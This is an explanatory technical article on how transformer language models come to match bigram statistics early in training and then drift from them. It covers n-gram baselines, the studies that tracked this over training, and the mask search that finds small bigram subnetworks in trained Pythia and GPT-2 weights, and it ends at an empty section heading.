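# Bigram circuits in transformer language models: how they persist through training and weaken late in it

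## What a bigram circuit is

A bigram prediction is a guess at the next word of a text from the current word alone. Transformer language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, come close to making bigram predictions early in training and later drift away from them. When training ends, a small set of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can still make those predictions by itself. Late in training, though, it takes more weights to reproduce them equally well.

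The drift is visible in the outputs of many models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) traced it across three kinds of network. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) isolated the small set of weights in models of up to about a billion parameters.

### Predicting from counts

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cheapest way to get such probabilities is to count. Suppose the token "of" occurs 50 times in a corpus (a body of text) and "the" comes right after it 30 times. The bigram estimate of the probability of "the" after "of" is then 30/50, or 0.6. In general,

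$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{C(w_{i-1}\,w_i)}{C(w_{i-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of times the token or pair of tokens occurs.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calculates bigram probabilities from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, California. "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 0.33. The probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66. A table of these probabilities takes into account only the immediately preceding word, but it still reflects some grammar, since the word after "to" is usually a verb. It also reflects a little about the speakers, since "Chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "English" does.

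A bigram is a pair of consecutive tokens. More generally, an n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last token from the n−1 before it. A unigram model predicts each token using only its overall frequency. Increasing n makes predictions more specific but leaves fewer examples to base each one on. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to estimate the probabilities of whole sentences by counting them.

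Researchers compare a neural network with a table of counts using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that occurred. Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If "the" follows "of" 60% of the time, its bigram surprisal there is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51 nats. A token that follows "of" only once in 50 times has a surprisal of 3.91 nats. Training a language model means lowering its average surprisal over a very large amount of text.

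The bigram surprisal correlation, r, is the Pearson correlation between the network's surprisal and the bigram table's surprisal across the tokens in a long stretch of text. A value of 1 means that the paired surprisals fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Chang and Bergen prefer r to a direct measure of prediction error because it is easier to compare across models and takes less compute. It is also less strict, because it uses only the surprisal of the token that occurred and stays at 1 if one predictor's surprisals are exactly half the other's. A high r therefore shows that the same tokens are easy or hard for both predictors, but not that their probabilities are equal. A middling r doesn't prove that a network uses bigrams, since many tokens are easy to predict by any method.

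### One token's path through a transformer

In the text "a cup of", the last token is "of". The embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns this token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads, and an MLP part. At the position of "of", a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including its own, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Information about "cup" can reach "of" only through attention. The MLP part, sometimes called a feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back.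 After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) converts the scores into probabilities.

Since every layer adds to the same total, the final scores split into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full version, which in outline is

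$$\text{scores} = W_U x + W_U\,(\text{sum of attention outputs}) + W_U\,(\text{sum of MLP outputs})$$

with $x$ the embedding of the current token. (The split ignores a normalisation step that rescales the vectors along the way.) The term $W_U x$ depends on the current token and on nothing else. The MLP outputs can depend on it alone too, provided that attention has not already mixed in material from other positions: an MLP layer that receives a function of the current token returns another function of the current token.

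A bigram prediction depends only on the current token. That token's identity is in the residual stream from the start, at the position where the model makes the prediction, so the model doesn't need to fetch anything from earlier in the text. Attention layers can still take part, because a head may attend to its own position.

### The transformer with no layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pushed this to its limit with a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. If $t$ is a column of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the current token, the scores are

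$$W_U W_E\, t$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a square table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by $t$ picks out one column. The model therefore makes the same prediction after every "of", whatever came before it. Averaged over all occurrences of "of" in the corpus, surprisal is lowest when this prediction matches the observed frequencies, such as 0.6 for "the". The best this model can do is learn bigram statistics, with each column containing the logarithms of the bigram probabilities plus a constant that softmax cancels.

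In practice, a bigram circuit can only approximate bigram statistics. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full table of bigram scores has 2.5 billion entries, while two matrices built on vectors of 512 numbers hold about 51 million between them. Some models also use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, with $W_U$ as the transpose of $W_E$. The table is then symmetric, so the score for "Obama" after "Barack" has to equal the score for "Barack" after "Obama", even though the first order is much more common in English.

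A full transformer still contains the product $W_U W_E$ as its direct path from embedding to unembedding. Elhage and colleagues argue that this path can affect only the bigram part of the prediction, but that other components also contribute to that part, so the path holds only the remainder. It often seems to cover pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack Obama". The remainder can be small. When Chang and Bergen kept only the embeddings, unembeddings and normalisation parameters of trained models, the bigram surprisal correlation was 0.31 at 160 million parameters and 0.63 at a billion, so much of the bigram information must be in the layers.

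How might a layer store it? Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write down a recipe for a single feed-forward matrix:

$$W_F = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \log P(j \mid i)\; u_j\, e_i^{\top}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $u_j$ is the vector that the unembedding matrix uses to score token $j$. The matrix above works as a lookup table from current tokens to next tokens. When it multiplies the embedding of "of", the terms for other current tokens nearly vanish, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. This leaves a sum of the vectors $u_j$, each weighted by $\log P(j \mid \text{of})$. The unembedding matrix then takes the dot product of that sum with each $u_j$, which recovers the log-probability of each next token. Real MLP layers are non-linear and trained embeddings are not random, so this construction proves only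 that one layer is enough in principle.

One result hints that real models also rely on their first MLP layer to represent the current token. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. They subtracted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output. Average surprisal over 3,000 web documents improved very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently get the information they need about the current token from the first MLP layer's output, which McDougall and colleagues therefore call the "effective embedding".

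### Bigrams of the corpus and bigrams of the prompt

Bigram statistics here are measured over the whole training corpus and describe how often one token follows another. A prompt also has its own bigram statistics, which can be very different. For example, "Quill" almost never follows "Mrs" in the corpus, but three pages into a story about a Mrs Quill, it is by far the best guess. A model can store the corpus frequencies in its weights and apply them to any prompt, but it has to work out the story's frequencies while processing it.

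Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this second task in isolation. They trained small transformers on sequences of two or three symbols and drew a new table of transition probabilities for every sequence, so that a stored table would be useless. The bigram estimate is then a matter of counting within the sequence. If the current symbol $i$ has already had $N_i$ successors, $c_{ij}$ of them the symbol $j$, and there are $k$ symbols in all, the estimate for $j$ is

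$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

With three symbols, and a current symbol that $j$ has followed three times out of four, this comes to 4/7, or 0.57.

Edelman and colleagues prove that two attention layers can do the counting. The first copies the identity of the previous token to each position. The second compares the current token with those copies and so attends to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. An attention head that does this second step is called an induction head. In its simplest form, it finds an earlier "Mrs" and copies the "Quill" that followed. One attention layer appears not to be enough. Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on text in which most token pairs followed corpus statistics, but the tokens that came after a few fixed tokens changed from sequence to sequence. Once one of these changing pairs had appeared in a sequence, a two-layer model predicted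 its repeats with over 99% accuracy, compared with around 55% for a one-layer model.

Bigram circuits, in the sense of Chang and Bergen, are about the corpus kind.

### Circuits, subnetworks and two tests

In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example from a transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero. The circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using twelve nodes (neurons and similar units) and nine connections between them. An early MLP layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and a later attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

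To test each circuit, Gao and colleagues froze every node outside it at that node's average value. The model could still do the task, so the circuit is sufficient for it. When they instead disabled the circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance collapsed, so the circuit is also necessary. Removing a part to see what changes is called ablation. Some researchers substitute an average value for the removed part, while others substitute zero.

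Chang and Bergen note that a component that performs a single step of a behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for it, while one that duplicates work done elsewhere in the network is sufficient but not necessary. The complete model is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a circuit explains a behaviour only if it also leaves out most of the network.

"Bigram circuit" is a looser name for what Chang and Bergen call a "bigram subnetwork". They avoid the word "circuit" and use "subnetwork" to mean any subset of the model's weights, without claiming that the subset divides into heads and layers with distinct intermediate functions. A bigram subnetwork is a subset whose outputs closely match bigram predictions when all the other weights are set to zero, except the embeddings, unembeddings and normalisation parameters, which always stay in place and are not counted among its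 "active parameters". A bigram subnetwork is therefore, by definition, sufficient to approximate bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen separately ask whether it is necessary for a broader behaviour, the full model's ability to predict text at all.

### Models with a public training history

Work of this kind requires a model's weights, and much of it uses two families of models that anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, comes in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only the final weights for each. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family designed for studying training. Its models come in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each has 154 public checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved before training, at each power of two up to step 512,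 and every thousand steps up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes at 2.1 billion tokens and the last step at 300 billion.

Checkpoints let researchers repeat a measurement on the same network at different points in training. Researchers need them to tell whether a bigram subnetwork found in a finished model was there all along, and whether it used to be smaller. For GPT-2, these checkpoints come from copies of the model that other researchers have trained and released. Michaelov and colleagues used copies in two sizes from the Mistral project, and Chang and Bergen used a replication of GPT-2 small that Chang and other colleagues described in 2024.

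Pythia's embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, so the direct path does not have to treat "Barack Obama" and "Obama Barack" alike. Within each Pythia layer, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, whereas in GPT-2 attention runs first. Pythia also adds position information only inside attention. Its first MLP layer therefore receives only the current token's embedding, so what it adds to the residual stream depends only on that token.

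## How closely model outputs follow bigrams during training

Early in training, a language model's predictions first resemble a table of word frequencies, then a table of bigram probabilities, then n-gram tables with longer contexts. Researchers have found this order in transformers of many sizes and in other kinds of network. They run a network on the same text at successive checkpoints and measure how close its probabilities are to those of an n-gram model. This method works on any network that outputs probabilities, but it can't show how the network computes them.

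### The first measurements

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared how networks and children learn words. They trained four networks of 37 to 109 million parameters: GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides) and two LSTMs, an older recurrent design. They measured the average surprisal of each of 611 words at about 200 points in training. Many of the surprisal curves first moved towards the value implied by the word's raw frequency, even when that made the prediction worse. For example, "lollipop" is so rare that predicting by frequency gives it a lower probability than guessing uniformly at random, but an LSTM's surprisal for it still moved towards the frequency-based value.

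To compare whole distributions, Chang and Bergen used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log_2\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $P$ is the n-gram model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the network's. Suppose a bigram table gives "the" a probability of 0.6 after "of", and the network gives it 0.9. If all other tokens count as a single outcome, the divergence is 0.45 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

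The outputs of all four networks approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. During the approach, their divergence from the bigram distribution also fell, mainly because unigram and bigram predictions overlap. In the two left-to-right networks, it fell to roughly 3.86 bits, the average divergence between the bigram and unigram tables. But as the outputs of all four networks moved away from the unigram distribution, they kept getting closer to the bigram distribution, until their divergence from it reached a minimum and began to rise.

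Chang and Bergen remark that the transformers had no architectural reason to favour adjacent tokens, since their position vectors start out random. This is true of BERT, which can use both neighbours of a masked word only through attention, but not of GPT-2, whose residual stream already holds the current token when it predicts the next one.

Grammar tests gave a similar order. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues used BLiMP, which has 67 grammatical challenges with a thousand sentence pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence ("Galileo had talked to Bell") a higher probability than the faulty one ("This car had talked to Bell"). They correlated a small GPT-2's accuracies on the 67 challenges with those of n-gram models. The correlation with the unigram model started high and dropped quickly.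 From some point on, the network resembled the bigram model more than any other n-gram model, though this similarity peaked early and then declined. Early in training, however, a transformer that ignored word order resembled the network more than any n-gram model did.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia on synthetic text. They counted bigrams in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and used the counts to generate sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The bigram table's average surprisal on this text, 2.04 bits per byte, is the lowest expected value for any model, and a network's excess over it is the network's KL divergence from the table. Pythia's surprisal reached a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, then fell again and ended below its earlier low.

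Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a sequence to predict later parts. In the 12-billion-parameter model, surprisal on bigram text began to decline over the course of a sequence only after step 8,000. The smaller models got worse again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all the models learn bigrams early and that the larger ones have more room to keep them. But larger models being better at picking up the pattern from the sequence itself could also explain their curves.

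In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained GPT-2 five times, each with a different random seed and data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. On a million tokens of unseen text, the correlation with unigram surprisal peaked around step 1,000. The peaks for 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams followed in that order.

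At step 100, "the", commas and full stops made up 99.8% of the text these models generated. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first", often more than once. Any two neighbouring words in such a completion fit together plausibly, but the whole makes no sense. By step 10,000, the models could finish "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life". The five runs were most alike when they matched the unigram distribution. They then diverged slightly until about the 5-gram stage, after which they converged again.

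### The same order in three kinds of network

Michaelov and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,418 model instances, each a network at one checkpoint. Their Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and include two sizes smaller than the original eight. Each of the five smallest sizes has ten copies with different random seeds. The comparison also includes four copies each of two GPT-2 sizes.

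To see whether the order depends on the transformer design, they trained 18 more networks: six small Pythias, six Mambas and six RWKVs. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. The three designs received the same sequences at the same steps, for 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

These models don't all divide text into the same tokens, so Michaelov and colleagues counted whole words. For each network they took the counts from the corpus it had trained on. For sequences missing from the corpus, they used a method known as Stupid Backoff:

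$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_i)}{C(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1})} & \text{if the whole sequence occurs} \\[2ex] 0.4 \; S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+2} \ldots w_{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a word never follows the previous four words in the corpus, but follows the last three of them 10% of the time, its 5-gram score is 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04. The scores don't add up to 1, but on corpora of this size they perform about as well as proper probabilities.

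The test words came from a new dataset, Natural Words in Context. Michaelov and colleagues took sentences from a web crawl, discarded any that appeared in either training corpus, and picked one word from each, always the fifth word or later. The main analysis uses 77,999 of these words and correlates log-probabilities, which gives the same r as correlating surprisals.

In every family of models, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, then trigrams, and so on. The earlier study of five GPT-2 runs had shown which n-gram model the networks matched best at each step. Michaelov and colleagues showed that the best match changes because the correlation with longer n-grams rises while the correlation with shorter ones falls.

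The transformer, Mamba and RWKV models behaved almost identically. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two of the 18 models was at least 0.93, even across architectures. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the task of predicting the next word may shape these stages more than anything else does. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly, so larger ones might behave differently.

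Model size made little difference to the order, but correlation with short n-grams fell more in larger models. Small models ended up about as close, or nearly as close, to the longer n-grams as large ones did, but stayed closer to the short ones. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to make full use of longer contexts.

The fully trained Pythia models in Chang and Bergen's work on subnetworks show the same trend with tokens instead of words. Their bigram surprisal correlation falls from 0.737 at 70 million parameters to 0.690 at 160 million, 0.650 at 410 million and 0.632 at a billion. OpenAI's GPT-2 models are a little lower, at 0.624 for the small model and about 0.58 for the medium and large models.

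### Frequent words keep an advantage

Frequent words also tend to be probable in context, so a network that matched 5-grams perfectly would still correlate with raw frequency. To separate the two, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint:

$$\log P_{\text{model}} = \beta_1 \log P_{\text{unigram}} + \beta_5 \log P_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_s\,(\text{similarity}) + \text{error}$$

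Similarity measures how close a word is in meaning to the words before it. It is the cosine between the word's vector and the average vector of those words, all taken from a separate, simpler model. All the variables are rescaled to the same spread, and each coefficient gives the effect of one predictor when the other two stay fixed.

The coefficients go through three phases:

1. The unigram coefficient climbs steeply from about zero and peaks together with the unigram correlation. The similarity coefficient rises too, while the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero.
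2. The unigram coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
3. All three change more slowly and begin to level off. Larger models end with a smaller unigram coefficient and a larger 5-gram coefficient than small ones.

The phases occur at different training steps in different models. Larger Pythia models generally reach them earlier, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 models reaches them before the larger one. Measuring training in tokens instead of steps does not make the timing any more consistent across models.

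The unigram coefficient never falls to zero. If two words have the same 5-gram probability, the network still tends to give the more frequent one a higher probability. Michaelov and colleagues describe this as over-predicting frequent words relative to their 5-gram probability, but it is not necessarily a mistake. When a five-word sequence is missing from the corpus, its 5-gram score is only a rough estimate from shorter sequences, and a word's frequency may then help predict whether it comes next.

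This regression tests unigrams and has no bigram term. Michaelov and colleagues note that their result agrees with the finding that bigram circuits persist through training, but a lasting preference for frequent words doesn't show a lasting preference for frequent word pairs. Testing that would require adding bigram probability to the regression and checking whether its coefficient stayed positive with the 5-gram term included.

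At their peak, the three predictors together explain between 86% and 98% of the variance in a network's log-probabilities, depending on the model. This peak comes when the unigram coefficient is highest, so the network is still predicting mostly by unigram frequency. The share explained then falls sharply before levelling off, but after the first steps of training it stays above 50% even in the largest models. It falls furthest in the largest Pythia models, which by then already outperform the small ones on standard benchmarks. Their predictions probably draw on cues that none of the three predictors captures.

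These results hardly changed when the n-gram counts came from the other corpus, so the networks seem to follow general regularities of English more than quirks of their own training text.

### Matching a model's predictions with n-gram rules

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) looked for the n-gram rule that best fits each prediction, whereas a regression gives each predictor the same weight for every word. A rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and keeps, ignores or generalises over each one. These choices give 378 rules. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule uses the counts of what follows exactly those three tokens, and another uses the counts of what follows "the", any token, and then "dog".

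Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter one on Wikipedia. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely token. They did for 79% of predictions on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

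With only one token of context, the choice is between the bigram and unigram rules, and agreement drops to 30.0% on TinyStories and 24.3% on Wikipedia. Bigrams alone therefore describe a finished model's predictions poorly. On TinyStories, agreement rises to about 45% with two tokens of context and about 62% with four.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the rules match the model, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer. A single fixed procedure, which always uses the longest matching context of up to seven tokens, agrees with the model 56.7% of the time on TinyStories and 43.9% on Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit a new sentence.

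Nguyen measured the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the best available rule over training, and found the same pattern as the correlation studies. When the rules can use at most four tokens of context, this distance shrinks and then grows. With a limit of six or seven tokens, it is still shrinking when training ends.

Nguyen also tested bigram knowledge more directly by giving the TinyStories model a single token and comparing its prediction with the bigram table. The model almost never has to predict from a single token during training, because nearly every token in a training sequence has others before it. Its predictions were closer to the table for common tokens than for rare ones. A second transformer, trained to see only the current token, matched the table much more closely than the first. Nguyen takes the gap between the two models as a measure of how much surrounding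 context dilutes a model's learning of bigrams.

### Why outputs cannot settle the question

Real text has bigram structure, so the outputs of any model that predicts English well will correlate with bigrams to some degree. The size of this correlation is weak evidence of how the model makes its predictions. The fully trained billion-parameter Pythia can use all the preceding text, but its r is practically the same as when its embeddings and unembeddings are used without any layers and predict from the current token alone.

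Part of any such correlation comes from word frequency alone. The logarithm of a bigram probability splits into two terms:

$$\log P(w \mid c) = \log P(w) + \log \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

The first term is the log frequency of the word $w$. The second, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much the current token $c$ raises or lowers the chance of $w$. If "the" makes up 5% of a corpus and 60% of the tokens after "of", the terms are −3.00 and 2.48, and their sum is the bigram log-probability, −0.51. A network that had learned only word frequencies would get the first term right, so its outputs would correlate with bigrams.

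*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tests two language models with probes, which are regressions that predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. The probes recovered unigram log-probability best, and they recovered the full bigram log-probability much better than the mutual information. Much of a good fit to bigrams can therefore come from unigram frequency.

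The rise and fall of the correlation is better evidence about the networks than its level. Chang and Bergen argued in 2021 that if networks resembled the unigram table only because real text does, they would not move away from it as their predictions of real text improved. The same reasoning applies to bigrams, so the early peak reflects something about the networks, though what produces it remains an open question. Chang and colleagues caution that a model can reach the same surprisal by different internal strategies at different times, and Mamba and RWKV reach a bigram stage without any attention layers.

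Nor does a falling correlation show that a bigram mechanism has gone. A transformer's scores are a sum of contributions from its parts. Suppose, as a simplification, that its surprisal is also a sum, of a bigram part $B$ and an unrelated context part $C$ with standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_C$. The correlation between the total and the bigram part is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_C^2}}$$

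When the context part is zero, r is 1. When its standard deviation grows to 1.2 times that of the bigram part, r falls to 0.64, about the level of the fully trained billion-parameter Pythia, even though the bigram part has not changed. r could fall by the same amount if the bigram part shrank while the context part stayed the same. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the weights, where Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks long after the full models' outputs had moved away from bigrams.

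## Finding bigram subnetworks in trained weights

A model has too many subsets of weights to search for a bigram subnetwork by trying each one. The layers of the billion-parameter Pythia contain 805 million weights, so there are 2 to the power of 805 million subsets. Chang and Bergen used continuous sparsification, which replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each weight with a sliding scale. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains the models, adjusts each weight's position on this scale, while the method gradually forces the scale back to yes or no.

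### Learning a mask over frozen weights

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, devised the method to make networks smaller, and they trained the weights while learning which ones to keep. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied it to trained models without changing their weights. In one experiment, they trained networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures by two rules at once: whether one shape was inside another, and whether the shapes touched. They then searched the trained weights for a subset that followed only one of the rules. Chang and Bergen use the same procedure to look for bigram prediction in larger language models.

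Each weight $w$ in the layers gets an adjustable number $m$, which starts at 0. The model then runs with a scaled version of the weight:

$$w' = w \cdot \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, here called the mask value. A mask value of 1 keeps the weight and 0 removes it. At the start every mask value is 0.5, so every weight has half its trained size. Gradient descent changes only the $m$'s, to lower this loss:

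$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{j} P(j \mid i)\,\log Q_M(j) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \sigma(\beta m_k)$$

$P(j \mid i)$ is the bigram probability of token $j$ after the current token $i$, $Q_M(j)$ is the masked model's probability for $j$, and $N$ is the number of weights with a mask value.

The first term is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. It equals their KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the mask, so lowering it brings the masked model's whole distribution closer to the bigram table. This is a stricter target than a high bigram surprisal correlation (r).

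The second term is λ times the average mask value, which penalises keeping weights. With λ = 100, a subnetwork that keeps 1% of the weights adds 1 to the loss, and one that keeps 0.17% adds 0.17. With λ = 0, keeping weights adds nothing to the loss. Chang and Bergen ran the search on each finished model with eight values of λ, from 0 to 1,000.

β sharpens the sigmoid. It is the inverse of a temperature that starts at 1 and is divided by 1.001 after every step, so after 5,000 steps β is 1.001 to the power of 5,000, or about 148. For a weight with m = 0.05, the mask value is σ(0.05), or about 0.512, at the starting temperature and σ(7.4), or about 0.999, after 5,000 steps. For m = −0.05, it falls to about 0.001 over the same period. For m = 0.01, it is still only 0.81 after 5,000 steps, but it is practically 1 after 10,000, when β is close to 22,000.

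Without this sharpening, the search could end with a mask value such as 0.3, which would scale a weight to 30% of its size. Savarese and colleagues require a final mask of zeros and ones so that the search selects weights rather than adjusting them. A sharp sigmoid is also almost flat except near m = 0, so once a mask value is close to 0 or 1, its gradient nearly vanishes and the value tends to stay there.

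The search stops when the number of mask values between 0.1 and 0.9 falls below 1% of the number above 0.9. For a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, this leaves at most about 14,000 values in that range. Rounding then sets every mask value to 0 or 1. Most searches took between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, with each step using 32 sequences of 128 tokens from English web text. That is 20 to 41 million tokens, compared with the 300 billion used to train Pythia.

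The mask does not apply to the embeddings, the unembeddings or the parameters of layernorm, the normalisation step. Even the smallest subnetwork therefore includes all of these trained parameters. In the billion-parameter Pythia, the embeddings and unembeddings alone contain about 206 million.

### Sizes and correlations in finished models

In all eight finished models, the search found a subnetwork with r above 0.95. The best values range from 0.961 in Pythia 70M to 0.987 in Pythia 1B. Chang and Bergen report that cross-entropy gives a similar pattern.

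As λ falls and subnetworks grow, r rises and then levels off at roughly 10 million active parameters, regardless of model size. That is about 12% of the maskable weights in Pythia 160M and 1.2% in Pythia 1B. This is expected if the number of weights needed depends mainly on the bigram table, which is much the same for each of these models. The plateau must eventually end, because a subnetwork that keeps every weight is the full model, which has a lower r.

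Large subnetworks contain many weights that don't contribute to bigram prediction. With λ = 0, most searches kept about half of all weights, because little pushed most weights in either direction from their starting value of 0.5. A kept weight may also output information that only removed weights would have used. So in each of five models, Chang and Bergen chose for closer study the sparsest subnetwork whose r was within 0.04 of the λ = 0 result.

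| Model | r, full model | r, best subnetwork | r, sparse subnetwork | Active parameters in sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million (8.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million (0.17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 small, replication | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million (0.10%) |

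In Pythia 1B, removing more than 99.8% of the weights in the layers raises the correlation (r) between the model's surprisal and bigram surprisal from 0.632 to 0.959. Squaring r gives the share of variance that a linear fit explains, so bigram surprisal accounts for 40% of the variance in the full model's surprisal and 92% in the subnetwork's.

The subnetwork's output also looks like bigram text. Given "This is a sentence that", the full Pythia 1B model continued with a remark about friends and family members, while its sparse subnetwork continued with "the most of the most popular in the first time". Small GPT-2 models generate similar text around step 1,000 of training.

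### Random layers and trained embeddings

These results show that a small part of a finished model is sufficient for bigram predictions, but not that training put a bigram predictor there. To see how much the search could achieve by itself, Chang and Bergen repeated it in models with random weights and also tested trained embeddings with no layers. In the table below, "embeddings" includes the unembeddings, and every search uses λ = 0.

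| What makes the prediction | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a fully random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of random layers, with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings with one fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

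A randomly initialised model contains no information about English, so whatever its subnetwork gets right must come from the choice of weights to keep. In Pythia 1B, that choice gives an r of 0.896, though some of this may reflect word frequency alone. The trained model's subnetwork reaches 0.987. The difference is clearer in the share of variance left unexplained, which is 20% for the random model and under 3% for the trained one.

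That gap disappears when the random layers get trained embeddings. In Pythia 1B, r is then 0.986, almost the same as in the fully trained model, and in Pythia 160M it is no lower. So when the search can keep any number of weights, trained layers offer almost no advantage over random ones. Chang and Bergen conclude that trained embeddings are much of the reason bigram subnetworks exist in trained models. Training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar surroundings, such as the days of the week, so a mask that works for one of them will probably work for the others, even if the layers are random.

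However, the embeddings alone don't make good bigram predictions, reaching only 0.628 in Pythia 1B. The product of the unembedding and embedding matrices in these full-size models is evidently not the bigram table that Elhage and colleagues described for a transformer with no layers. The embeddings contain information about which tokens follow which, but in a form that the unembedding matrix can't use directly.

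In Pythia 1B, the conversion takes little more than a change of coordinates: one linear map between the embeddings and the unembeddings raises r from 0.628 to 0.936. Chang and Bergen fitted this map by ridge regression, a version of least squares that discourages large coefficients, to approximate the bigram subnetwork's final vector for each token from that token's embedding. The map is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with about 4.2 million entries, three times as many as the sparse subnetwork has active parameters, and fitting it also adds bigram information from outside.

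In Pythia 160M, however, the linear map reaches only 0.615, compared with 0.921 in the GPT-2 replication, whose vectors have the same length. Pythia 160M's embeddings apparently need a non-linear transformation. Its sparse subnetwork is also by far the largest of the three models', with 7.2 million weights compared with 0.9 million in the replication. A harder conversion may take more weights, but three models are too few to establish that.

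The trained embeddings supply much of the information needed to predict bigrams, but the layers after them still have to convert it into a prediction. Trained layers can do this, and so can random layers with a suitable mask, in which case the mask contains the information about how to do the conversion.

### The search as a form of training

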